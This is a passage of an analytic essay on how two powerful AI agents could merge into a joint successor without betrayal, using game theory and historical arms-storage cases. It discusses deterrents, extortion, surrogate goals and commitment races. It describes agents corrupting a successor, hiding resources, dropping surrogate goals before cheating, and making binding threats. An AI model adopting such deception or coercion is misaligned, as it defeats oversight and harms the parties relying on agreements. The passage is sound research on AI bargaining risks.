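If C is 10 days, b is 2, d is 1 and w is 3, the recovery time R should be between 4 and 8 days. If the agents relied on monthly inspections instead of an alarm, d could be as long as 30 days. R would then have to exceed 33 days, by which time the betrayer would have been secure for weeks. Even with d at 1 day, no recovery time would work against a faster betrayer. If C were 5 days, R would have to be less than 3 days to punish betrayal but more than 4 to prevent a surprise attack. A betrayer that had corrupted a very capable successor might need only hours to become secure.

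If both agents have vaults, each can respond to an alarm on the other's vault by opening its own. If recovery times are equal, the agent that opened its vault first is armed for d days before the other. An immediate alarm removes most of this advantage, but a false alarm could cause both agents to race to rearm.

### Weapons containers in Nepal

Nepal's government and its Maoist rebels ended a ten-year civil war in November 2006. The next month they agreed on how to store their weapons while they worked out what would become of the rebel army. Under the *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (2006), from the PA-X database of peace agreements, the rebels moved into seven main camps and 21 satellite camps. They locked their weapons in white containers in the main camps, and the Maoist commander of each camp kept the key.

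The United Nations supplied the locks and watched the containers by camera around the clock. A device on each door recorded when anyone opened it. If someone opened a door without first switching off the alarm, sirens would sound in both the UN office and the commander's office. UN monitors also inspected at random and without warning.

The Nepal Army had to store an equal number of weapons in the same way, and one of its own commanders kept the key, according to The Himalayan Times' *UNMIN completes NA weapons registration*. UN News' *Completing registration of Nepal Army weapons, UN ends first phase of process* reports that each side had 2,855 weapons of similar types in storage by April 2007. The United Nations had registered 3,475 Maoist weapons in all. The difference of 620 is close to the number the rebels could keep at hand, since the agreement allowed camp guards up to 525 and the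 rebels kept another 96 to protect their leaders.

The commanders could presumably have rearmed their troops within minutes, but not in secret, which gave both sides some insurance. The war did not resume, though the containers were not the only reason. The Maoists also had a good prospect of gaining power peacefully, and they became the largest party in the elections of April 2008.

As in El Salvador, the monitors could check only the weapons that the rebels declared. Ian Martin, the head of the UN mission, said the mission would never be able to confirm whether the Maoists had registered all their arms (Oneindia, 2007). It had registered about nine people as Maoist fighters for every weapon. Small Arms Survey's *Legacies of War* estimates that the Maoists still had about 6,000 firearms in 2012, after 3,475 had passed to the army. Abuses also continued after the guns were locked up. According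 to Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*, Maoists reportedly killed 12 people and abducted 304 in violence connected with the 2008 elections.

The arrangement also lasted much longer than planned because the two sides could not agree on how many Maoist fighters should join the army. The government and other parties came to believe the UN presence encouraged the Maoists to delay. The mission left in January 2011, before the question was settled. Later that year, days after their party returned to power, Maoist commanders handed the keys to a committee responsible for the former fighters, according to BBC's *Nepal's former Maoist rebels hand over their weapons*. The army took control of the weapons in April 2012, five years after they went into storage. If two merging agents agreed on a vault but not on a date for closing it, they could face a similar delay, and the risk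 of an accident would remain throughout.

### The IRA's inspected arms dumps

The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, promised in May 2000 to put its weapons completely and verifiably beyond use. As a first step, it let Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, a senior figure in South Africa's African National Congress, inspect some of its arms dumps. The IRA kept possession of the weapons.

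Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa (2000), in *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps*, said they had seen a substantial amount of military material, safely stored, and had made sure that nobody could use it undetected. They did not explain how. They found no tampering when they returned in October 2000 and May 2001.

According to *Full text of arms report* (Ramaphosa and Ahtisaari, 2001), the May visit should have taken place in the first three months of the year. About seven months therefore passed between the second and third reports. If the inspectors relied on their visits to detect tampering, the IRA could have emptied a dump in November and used the weapons long before anyone noticed. The next inspection would have revealed the breach too late to warn of an attack.

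The inspections also covered only the dumps that the IRA chose to show. Cadwallader reported in the Irish Echo that there were thought to be three. In Parliament, Lord Laird asked whether the inspections had produced a detailed list of weapons and, if not, what use they were. The minister described the contents only in general terms and stressed the inspectors' assurance about detection (Hansard, 2000).

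David Trimble, the leader of the Ulster Unionists, called the inspections a confidence-building measure but not a permanent solution, according to The Irish Times' *Inspections of dumps are not final answer says Trimble*. He wanted a timetable for putting the weapons beyond use. Disarmament was slow at first. By October 2000, the commission in charge of it had been unable to renew contact with the IRA, and other armed groups were refusing to give up their weapons until the IRA began, according to The Irish Times' *IRA weapons dumps re-inspected*. The IRA reminded the British government of its promises to withdraw troops and reform the police. The inspections may have reassured people that the IRA was sincere, but they left each side waiting for the other to act.

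### Turner's plan for nuclear escrow

Admiral Stansfield Turner, a former director of the CIA, proposed a more ambitious scheme in the late 1990s. As he described it in *A US Initiative to Cage the Nuclear Genie*, the United States would begin by removing perhaps 1,000 nuclear warheads from their launchers and storing them some distance away. It would invite Russian observers to count the warheads, make surprise inventories, and check that no others had taken their place on the launchers. If Russia did the same, both countries would continue in steps. Eventually every nuclear state would join, and no warhead in the world would be ready to fire.

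Turner called this "strategic escrow", though no neutral party would hold the weapons. Each country would keep its own, and the observers could raise the alarm if a country took its weapons back, but could not stop it. Turner (1998), in *A New Nuclear Triad*, estimated that reassembling the weapons would take three or four days, which would leave time for diplomacy. The ability to rebuild the arsenals would insure against cheating.

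A president could start the process without a treaty. Turner's precedent was President Bush's order in September 1991 to withdraw most American tactical nuclear weapons from forward bases and ships, which Mikhail Gorbachev quickly followed. Starting with 1,000 warheads would carry little risk, because the United States would still have thousands ready to use. Turner acknowledged that a country might put elaborate fakes into storage, but expected new technical devices to expose them.

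The plan did not take effect, so there is no record of what it might have prevented. In 1998, Turner's *One Way to Summit Success* was still urging the American and Russian presidents to adopt it. Blair's *De-alerting Strategic Forces* later found that both countries kept about a third of their strategic arsenals ready to launch. Narrower forms of the idea have survived. *Lock Them Up*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), proposes moving the warheads for shorter-range weapons in Europe to a few storage sites and verifying that none remain at the bases.

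Hall, Capello and Lambert (1998), in *A Post-Cold War Nuclear Strategy Model*, objected that most proposals to restructure nuclear forces failed to show how they would preserve deterrence and stability in a crisis. Escrow is somewhat vulnerable to this objection. Once all the warheads were in storage, a country that feared war would have a strong reason to retrieve its own before the other side did, and a few known storage sites would make tempting targets. Turner answered that even a small surviving force could do unacceptable damage.

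Turner's scheme suits the last two powerful agents better than Nepal's does because it needs no outsider. Each agent could post a monitor at the other's vault. But the monitor would be a machine, which the host could try to corrupt or deceive. The countries in Turner's plan would also survive to reclaim their weapons, whereas a merging agent could rely on such a vault only until the agent shut down.

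### The merge game

In 2009, Dai proposed that the successor could deal with an agent that failed to hand over its resources. The proposal assumes secure joint construction, in which the agents supervise each other as they build the successor. In the online discussion that followed, another participant described the merger as a game with simple rules.

Each player submits a joint plan for both players and a fallback strategy for itself alone. If the two joint plans are identical, both players carry out that plan. Otherwise, each player carries out its own fallback strategy.

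The running example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if each agent can either keep faith or betray, and mutual betrayal leaves each with the 40 it would have had without a merger. The paperclip agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Staple agent keeps faith | Staple agent betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip agent keeps faith | 50, 50 | 0, 90 |
| Paperclip agent betrays | 90, 0 | 40, 40 |

If the two agents play the game directly, they betray each other. In the merge game, both can submit the plan "we both keep faith", with "I betray" as the fallback if their plans don't match. If the paperclip agent submits a different plan, hoping to get 90, the staple agent betrays too. The paperclip agent then gets at most 40, less than the 50 it would have got by agreeing.

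*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) describes the same device as a mediator that acts for any player that commits to it. The mediator cooperates if both players commit, and if only one commits, it betrays the other on that player's behalf. In the running example, if an agent's partner commits, the agent gets 50 by committing and 40 by betraying. If the partner betrays, the agent gets 40 either way. If the partner cooperates without committing, the agent gets 90 either way, because the mediator betrays the partner. An agent therefore never does worse by committing than by betraying.

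Ivanov and colleagues also trained mediators alongside learning agents. When they trained the mediator only to maximise the agents' total reward, agents sometimes refused to commit, either because the mediator did not serve their interests or because they could exploit others that had committed. Adding constraints based on each agent's incentives solved this problem. Likewise, a merging agent has to gain from handing over its own resources, regardless of how the merger affects the agents' total reward.

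### Which agreements the game can sustain

The agents could use the merge game to enforce many other bargains. An outcome can be an equilibrium of the game exactly when it gives each player at least its security value, the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the example, an agent that betrays gets at least 40 and one that keeps faith is guaranteed nothing, so the security value is 40.

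To see why, suppose a plan gives the staple agent only 35. The agent will not agree, because it can get at least 40 by submitting a different plan with betrayal as its fallback. If a plan instead gives each agent at least 40, each can attach the fallback that limits the other to its security value. An agent that departs from the plan then gets no more than its security value, so it gains nothing.

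The argument requires fallback strategies that can include random choices. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which a trendsetter wants to wear a different style from a copier. If the copier threatens to punish the trendsetter by always wearing style A, the trendsetter can choose B and get a payoff of 3. If the copier instead picks a style by tossing a coin, the trendsetter can expect only 2. Random choices remove the advantage a player gains from knowing its opponent's fixed choice.

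The plans must also be able to use a shared lottery, which makes them "correlated". Another game from the same paper shows why. Each player either fights or relinquishes. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, each gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself 2 by fighting. If they toss one coin to decide who relinquishes, each gets 5 on average. If they randomise separately, with the same odds, each gets at most about 3.1 on average, because they will sometimes both fight or both relinquish. The paperclip and staple agents face a similar choice when the universe can satisfy only one of them.

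In the running example, a shared lottery could honour the compromise 80 percent of the time and let the paperclip agent betray the staple agent the other 20 percent. The paperclip agent would expect 58 and the staple agent 40. Even this lopsided bargain is an equilibrium, so the merge game can enforce an agreement but does not determine which one the agents reach. If each agent insists on the version that favours itself, their plans never match, both get 40, and neither could do better by giving in.

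Kalai and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two-player games in which the players can choose whether to make conditional commitments. Such commitments can be circular. If two shops each promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. The merge game also avoids circularity, because it only requires checking whether two plans are the same.

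### How harsh the fallback should be

In a prisoner's dilemma, betraying a partner that will not cooperate punishes the partner and is the best way to protect oneself. In other games, the fallback that hurts the other player most may also hurt the player who uses it. Programming such a fallback into the successor makes it credible, for the same reason a dead-man switch is credible, but someone is still harmed if an agreement fails by accident.

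*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) compares two kinds of mediator to which players can delegate their decisions. A punishing mediator uses the players that delegate to do as much harm as possible to those that don't. In a restaurant-booking game, it would send everyone who had delegated to the same restaurant as a single holdout, so that hardly anyone got a table. A Pareto mediator starts with the moves that all players submit and changes the moves of those that delegate only if none of those players ends up worse off.

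In simulations with learning agents, the punishing mediator did as well as the Pareto mediator in random games with two players and two actions each, but it did worse as the number of players or actions grew. Few agents delegated to it when they had many actions. Threatening holdouts with the maximum penalty worked poorly among agents that were still learning and could not count on everyone to join.

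With only two players, an agent never loses by delegating its chosen move to a Pareto mediator. If both agents in the running example submitted "betray" and delegated, the mediator would give them 50 each instead of 40. If only one delegated, the submitted moves would stand. A successor could enforce a merger in the same way, without any threat beyond what each agent would have done on its own.

### A successor that takes the victim's side

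Dai added a step to the merge game to make it more like a real merger. After the agents have built the successor, each chooses whether to transfer its resources. Dai argued that this would not change the outcome, because the agents could program the successor to carry out their fallback strategies if one of them failed to transfer its resources.

In Dai's version, the successor pursues the agreed compromise only if both agents transfer their resources. If only one does, the successor acts exactly as that agent would have. An agent that transfers its resources is therefore still protected by them even if the other withholds its own.

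Suppose the paperclip agent hands over everything and the staple agent then refuses. The successor now has the paperclip agent's factories and weapons, and uses them as the paperclip agent would. The two sides are back where they started, with 40 each. The staple agent could have had 50 by transferring, so it has no reason to refuse, whereas without this fallback it might have taken 90 by refusing.

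One participant in the discussion objected that somebody must still go first in a related procedure, where each agent replaces itself with a new version that will honour agreements. A's new version cannot safely cooperate until it has confirmed that B has replaced itself too, and B's is in the same position. Unless both can switch in a single indivisible step, they are like two people on the telephone who agree to hang up on the count of three. The participant added that each agent would need some way of knowing that the other's transfer was complete and irrevocable, which would require being able to trust everyone with any remaining loyalty to the other.

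Dai replied that a joint successor changes the problem. The question is then whether either agent has an incentive to cheat after they have built the successor but before either has transferred anything. If an agent loses nothing by going first, the order does not matter. The critic answered that this was much the same point, because transferring first is safe only if the successor stays substantially identical to the old agent until the other side has kept its promise.

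Dai's reply seems right but incomplete, because the successor still has the difficult task of telling a refusal from a delay. This is similar to deciding when silence should trigger a dead-man switch. The staple agent might also transfer 95 percent of its resources and hide the rest. The successor would probably treat this as a completed transfer, because it has no better way to prove that nothing is hidden than the agents had. Ivanov and colleagues' model excludes this possibility because its players cannot pretend to commit and then act independently.

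### When the successor's protection is enough

If the successor is certain to be honest and ready, a retained deterrent adds nothing in the running example, because withholding already leaves an agent 10 worse off. Suppose instead that an agent considering betrayal assigns probability s to the successor protecting the victim. Its expected payoff from betrayal is then 40s + 90(1 − s), which is no more than the 50 from an honest merger if s is at least 0.8.

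When s is lower, a weapon outside the successor can make up the difference. If it acts only when the successor has failed to protect the victim, betrayal does not pay if

(1 − s)qD ≥ 40 − 50s.

When q is 0.8, D must be 50 if the successor offers no protection, 37.5 if s is 0.5, and about 21 if s is 0.7. The agents could therefore rely on a smaller weapon, which might also do less damage if it went off by accident.

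This calculation fails if the betrayer has corrupted the successor. The betrayer then knows that s is 0, however confident its partner is, so the partner again needs a D of 50 and a weapon outside the successor's reach.

Resources that cannot be transferred, such as privileges that depend on outsiders, cause a different problem. If 30 of the paperclip agent's 100 units of strength come from an alliance that ends when it shuts down, a successor acting on its behalf has only 70 and can lose even if it imitates the paperclip agent's decisions perfectly. The agent could keep running until its partner had transferred its resources, but then it would not have completed its own side of the bargain. If the staple agent has a weapon that only it can operate, that weapon could go into a monitored vault while everything else goes to the successor.

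The successor may also have to act for a victim that is weaker than its betrayer. Dai's fallback restores the victim's own position, so it cannot protect the victim better than the victim could have protected itself. While preparing for the merger, the staple agent may have learned where the paperclip agent's factories and weapons are. If it could now expect 60 from withholding its resources and fighting the successor, it would gain 10 by doing so. A separate deterrent with a q of 0.8 would need a D of 12.5 to remove that gain.

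The agents could instead give the successor a harsher fallback and all their weapons to carry it out. This should work well against an agent that merely refuses to transfer. But if one agent has corrupted the successor, that agent gains control of every weapon the other gives the successor.

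## How a deterrent changes the terms of the merger

A weapon that protects its owner from betrayal could also give its owner's goals more weight in the merged AI. In a LessWrong discussion that began in June 2017, one participant argued that sufficiently rational AIs would merge instead of fighting, and that if a paperclip-making AI had a button that could destroy half of the other side's utility, the merged AI would give paperclips a higher priority. The paperclip-maker would only need to be able to press the button if the talks failed.

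An agent uses a weapon for deterrence if it would fire only after its partner broke an agreement, and for extortion if it would also fire because its partner refused worse terms.

### Threat points

Each side's threat point is the outcome it would get if bargaining failed. The mathematician John Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which threats can play a role. In Nash's solution, as Ray and Vohra (2024) describe it, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their threat points. If agents A and B are dividing 100, and their threat points are d_A and d_B, A gets

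50 + (d_A − d_B)/2

and B gets the rest.

In the running example, both threat points are 40, so each agent gets 50. If A has a weapon that can lower B's threat point to 10 without lowering its own, A gets 65 and B gets 35. B would have had 40 on its own before the weapon existed, but it accepts 35 because its alternative is now 10. A button that halved B's threat point to 20 would give A 60.

An agent can gain from a threat even if carrying it out would hurt that agent, as long as it would hurt the other agent more. If the strike that reduced B to 10 also lowered A's payoff by 10, A would still get 60 from the merger. In Nash's model, players must carry out their threats if talks fail, and an automatic device could ensure that they do.

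A weapon that can deter betrayal is generally powerful enough for extortion. If it has a 0.8 probability of working, it must be able to inflict a loss of 50 to deter betrayal, which is more than either agent has before the merger. If A threatened to use such a weapon if talks failed, B could expect to keep only 8 without a deal, and A would get 66 from the merger.

### Arming before the merger

If both agents have weapons that use no resources and can reduce the other to 10, the advantages cancel out and each gets 50. But weapons usually use some. The table shows what each agent ends up with if a weapon uses 8 units of its owner's resources, with A's payoff first.

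| | B stays unarmed | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A stays unarmed | 50, 50 | 35, 57 |
| A arms | 57, 35 | 42, 42 |

Each agent does better by arming, whatever the other does. Both therefore arm and end up with 42, so each gains 2 from the merger instead of 10. If a weapon takes 12 to build, both still arm, but each ends up with 38, less than the 40 it began with. They would merge even then, because they have already spent the 12 and walking away would leave each with 28 at best.

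Another participant in the LessWrong discussion raised a similar worry, that the paperclip-maker would have an incentive to invest in weapons to improve its terms. The first participant replied that the AIs could skip the arms race by predicting how much each side would lose in it and bargaining accordingly. Suppose only A can build a weapon, and building it would reduce the total they have to divide by 8. By arming, A would get 57 and leave B with 35. If they agree to do without the weapon and split the 8 they save evenly, A gets 61 and B gets 39. The mere ability to arm is then worth 11 to A.

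This solution requires the agents to agree on how the arms race would have gone, but each has a reason to exaggerate its own prospects. The first participant suggested that B could promise A a larger share if an agreed check confirmed that A had a hidden advantage. Someone else objected that A would weaken its advantage just by telling B that it existed. Each agent would also need to be sure that the other was not secretly arming while they talked.

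### A weapon that fires only on betrayal

The agents could try to avoid the problem by keeping deterrents that can fire after a betrayal but never because talks have failed. Their threat points would stay at 40. They would still have to spend resources on the deterrents, but neither could improve its terms by building a bigger one. Dai's fallback strategy has this property, because the successor carries it out only after the agents have settled the terms.

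However, the owner of a weapon has little incentive to prove that it is limited in this way. Suppose B thinks there is a probability z that A's weapon would also fire after failed talks and reduce B to 10. B's threat point is then 40 − 30z, and A gets 50 + 15z. If z is 0.2, A gets 53 instead of 50. Because A gains from B's doubt, B should insist on proof before discussing terms.

The agents could use timing to provide some proof that their deterrents did not affect the terms. A weapon affects the terms only if it might work while they are negotiating, so they could settle the successor's goals first and install their deterrents afterwards. If A already has a weapon, A could rebuild it to require a code that only B knows, and B could hand over the code when they sign the agreement. A could not fire the weapon during the talks, but would not need B's permission later. This works only for weapons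 that B knows about.

A bond could work in a similar way. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a paper on how coalitions merge, notes that software agents can cheaply use collateral held in escrow, bonds they forfeit if they leave, and agreements that a shared protocol executes. A bond posted at signing gives nobody leverage before then. But if the agent would forfeit it for leaving, and not just for cheating, its partner could later demand better terms, knowing that the agent could not afford to leave.

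The agents could also show each other the programs that control their deterrents. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, discusses games between programs that can read each other's source code. But one trigger's code would not reveal a second trigger hidden in the hardware.

Even a proven limit leaves some room for extortion, because the agents may disagree about what counts as betrayal. A could accuse B of a minor breach, such as a late transfer, and offer to overlook it in return for a larger share. A precise schedule and an automatic trigger would make this harder, but would also make an innocent delay more likely to set off the weapon.

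### Refusing to reward threats

If B will never accept less than 50, and A knows this, A gains nothing by arming. But A may not believe it, or may have already committed to striking. The talks then fail and B is left with 10.

B could instead accept an extortionate demand, but rarely enough that A gains nothing by making it. If A demands 65 and B refuses 60 percent of the time, A expects 0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 40, or 50, which is no more than a fair offer would give it. If A makes the demand anyway, B still does badly and can expect only 20. The policy also assumes that the agents agree on what is fair.

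In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann warns that a commitment to refuse threats makes the threatener worse off, which may give it a reason to punish agents that make such commitments. Baumann does not consider this objection decisive. An agent must also be able to tell a threat from an offer of mutually beneficial trade, which Baumann thinks is quite hard.

Language models do not seem to have a consistent policy on threats. In a test from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra negotiated for a group of campers that had to share food, water and firewood with another group. The score was the two groups' combined points, with a maximum of 42. When the other group's leader proposed a division worth 40, the model pointed out that moving one package of firewood would raise the total to 42. The leader then threatened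 to walk away, and the model accepted the 40. It did so in all three runs, and in three more at a higher effort setting. Giving in lowered the score by only 2 points, so it may have been sensible, but an opponent that expects this response has a reason to make threats.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early trials some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others, even strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as much as to real ones. The models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, which are now old.

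### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make such a sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, she survives.

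Similarly, the staple agent could come to care as much about preventing the sphere as about keeping its factories. The paperclip agent could still use a threat to get 65. But if the talks failed, the paperclip agent would make a sphere, and the staple agent would keep the factories that gave it 40. A surrogate goal therefore makes failed talks less destructive but doesn't make the terms fairer.

Baumann says the surrogate goal should not distract the agent when nobody is threatening it, so it should concern something very rare, or apply only to things that someone makes to carry out a threat. It should also leave threats about as attractive as before. If the sphere is too expensive, Bob will go back to threatening Alice's life, but if it is too cheap, he will threaten her more often. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that this is hard to get right because the two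 sides may not know how attractive each threat is.

Bob must also believe that Alice's goals have changed. After the change, Alice has a reason to hide it, because she now wants to avoid threats involving the sphere. Baumann therefore suggests that it is easier to announce the change before making it.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing a threatener from burning its own money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a threat to burn money that would cost the threatener the same amount to carry out. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading them. They wanted a model to give in to both versions equally often.

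Simply telling the models about the surrogate goal worked much less well than fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples, or a three-step procedure. The first prompt in that procedure asks the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, the second asks it to translate the threat into an ordinary one, and the third, which need not mention surrogate goals, asks for a response. The researchers separated the steps partly because a model that knows the threat is harmless to its user may be less willing to give in. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour.

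A merging agent might be similarly reluctant to take its surrogate goal seriously. Suppose the paperclip agent adopts one so that the staple agent's retaliation would hit a harmless target. If the paperclip agent can drop the goal just before it cheats, the retaliation won't harm anything it cares about, and the deterrent will fail. Baumann recognises that agents may want to remove their surrogate goals, and suggests that they would have to commit to keeping them. The agents would also have to keep the surrogate goal out of the successor's compromise, or the successor might waste resources on preventing platinum spheres.

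### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalised a more general idea, the safe Pareto improvement. This is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The agents can therefore adopt it without agreeing on who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve and the worst outcome is for both to dare. The players could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but neither will agree to the toss if each expects the other to swerve anyway.

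In this version, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would normally never concede, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. Before playing, the two agree to choose "dare" or "swerve" in a token game and let the result determine what they do in the real one.

| Choices | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
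| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If player 1 chooses "dare" and player 2 chooses "swerve", player 2 concedes in the real game and player 1 gives it 3 of the 8. If both choose "dare", a lottery decides whether both dare or both swerve in the real game. Each payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5, so the two games have the same strategic structure. Players who would have dared in the original game should also dare in the token game, and whatever they choose, neither is worse off than in the original game.

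This argument assumes that players treat games with the same structure alike and never choose an option that is always worse for them than another. It also assumes that they keep their promises once they know the result. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) constructs safe Pareto improvements from commitments that others can verify afterwards. In a merger, the successor might have to verify those commitments.

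A token game would not help the agents in the running example if every successful bargain already divided the full 100. In a 65–35 or 35–65 split, neither agent can get more unless the other gets less, so the token game would have to leave both splits unchanged. But it must transform each agent's payoffs by multiplying them by one number and adding another, and if such a rule leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves them all unchanged, including the payoff from a war. Chicken offers more room for improvement because conceding produces a total of 8, while the ordinary outcomes produce at most 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players can nearly always find an improvement if they can also sell outsiders a contract that depends on the token game's result, but the last two powerful agents might have nobody to sell it to.

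*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another method, called renegotiation. The agents' programs compute the default outcome and, if it is wasteful, replace it with a better one. For example, if both agents demanded 65 and neither gave way, their programs could give each agent 40 instead of firing the weapons.

But the agents may demand more if a breakdown would hurt them less. Suppose an agent can either accept a guaranteed 50 or demand 65 and risk a breakdown. If a breakdown would leave it with 10, the demand is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 27 percent. If a breakdown would leave it with 40, the demand is worthwhile as long as the risk is below 60 percent. A partner that foresees this may refuse to renegotiate.

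*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that safe Pareto improvements can make conflict less damaging without shifting bargaining power. It also warns that AIs, or the people supervising them, might make commitments that rule out these improvements, or might remove other parties' incentives to agree to them. A companion guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), discusses how to test current models for such mistakes.

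### Commitment races

An agent can improve its terms without a weapon by committing first. If the paperclip agent rewrites itself so that it cannot accept less than 59, the staple agent does better to take 41 than to walk away with 40. But if both agents do this before learning of the other's commitment, they need a total of 118, which is more than the merger provides, so they cannot merge. If they have also set weapons to fire when talks fail, each ends up with 10.

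Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls this kind of contest a commitment race. The agents in such a race choose actions entirely for their expected consequences, so they give in to credible threats and make threats when they expect others to give in. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash. Being first depends less on time than on what each agent knows. An agent that learns of its rival's commitment before making its own has lost, so agents have an incentive to commit before they have thought carefully.

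Agents that only want to resist bullying can still end up at war. In an example from Kokotajlo's post, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which each side gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. They meet years later and fight because neither can change its policy.

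The difference between the two solutions can be very small. Suppose the paperclip agent has no use for more than 55 of the 100. Nash's solution still gives each agent 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the paperclip agent about 48.6 and the staple agent about 51.4, because the paperclip agent could gain at most 15 from the merger and the staple agent could gain up to 20. If each agent insists on the solution that favours it, they go to war over a difference of about 1.4.

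One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee commitment races and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may leave them too little time to work out which commitments are better. Another objection is that people rarely make devastating threats. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could make such a threat binding just by altering its code. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

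Merging agents could agree that their commitments would take effect only after a waiting period, during which each could see the other's commitments and withdraw its own. This would prevent some accidental clashes, but not if an agent had secretly bound itself beforehand.

The timing of a deterrent may also hint at its purpose. An agent that only wants protection from betrayal can install a dead-man switch after the terms are settled, but one that wants better terms needs the switch in place before its partner commits. An agent that installs one early therefore looks like an extortionist, even if it only fears that its partner will do the same. Surrogate goals, by contrast, may work best if agents adopt them early. Baumann suggests adopting one before committing to refuse threats, so that any punishment for refusing falls on the harmless target.

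## Giving up the deterrent, and the standoff if it is kept

Suppose two merging agents have kept their deterrents through the exposed interval and handed over everything else. They must then give up the deterrents, and an agent that disarms may be exposed again. A second weapon could protect it during this step, but it would later have to give up that weapon too, so the deterrent may only postpone the original problem.

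### When the last step is dangerous

An agent can safely disarm only if nobody could gain by betraying it afterwards, since it will no longer be able to retaliate. A completed merger with an honest successor meets this condition. The original agents have shut down, so neither can benefit from a betrayal, and the successor pursues the agreed compromise whether or not anyone threatens it. Removing the weapons then has no effect except to prevent accidents.

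If the original agents keep running alongside the successor, the last step is more dangerous. Suppose each still has some factories and a weapon. If the staple agent disarms, the paperclip agent could seize its factories or force the successor to favour paperclips. In the running example, an agent gains nothing by attacking if the successor has at least a 0.8 probability of protecting the victim. If the probability is lower, the staple agent should expect an attack after it disarms, so it should keep its weapon, which leaves the problem still unsolved.

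A corrupted successor looks like the result of a completed merger, but one of the agents has in effect survived inside it. The successor could behave perfectly until the last weapon was gone and then take everything. Keeping the weapons longer helps only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as an inspector finding the corruption.

The agents can estimate how long to wait. Suppose they store copies of themselves, so that both can return to the 40 they had before the merger if someone finds a flaw. Inspectors have a 2 percent chance per day of finding any flaw that exists, and the switches deter the successor from using it until then. The two switches also have a combined chance of about 0.2 percent per day of misfiring, which would leave both agents with nothing. If b is the probability that the partner planted a flaw, an extra day of waiting lowers an honest agent's expected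 payoff by about 0.002 × 50(1 − b) through the risk of a misfire and raises it by about 0.02 × 40b through the chance of finding a flaw.

These amounts are equal when b is about 0.11. An agent that starts below this level should disarm at once. One that starts at 0.2 should disarm after about 34 days if the inspectors have found nothing, because b will then have fallen to 0.11. Stored copies are also a risk, because a betrayer might wake its copy after the other side has disarmed.

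### Ways of disarming

The agents could destroy both weapons at the same moment, for example in one furnace while both watch, so that neither has to disarm first. This is harder if the weapons are far apart. It does not work for a weapon that is information, such as a damaging secret, because an agent cannot prove that it has destroyed every copy. If one agent has a hidden spare of any weapon, destroying both at once disarms only the other agent.

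Agents with many weapons can destroy most of them without such precautions. Suppose any one weapon would inflict the full loss of 90 on a betrayer, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of surviving an attack and reaching its target. To deter betrayal, the probability that retaliation works, q, must be at least 0.44. Ten weapons give a q of 0.97 and two give 0.51. An agent with ten can therefore destroy eight at any pace, but destroying the ninth is dangerous because it lowers q to 0.3.

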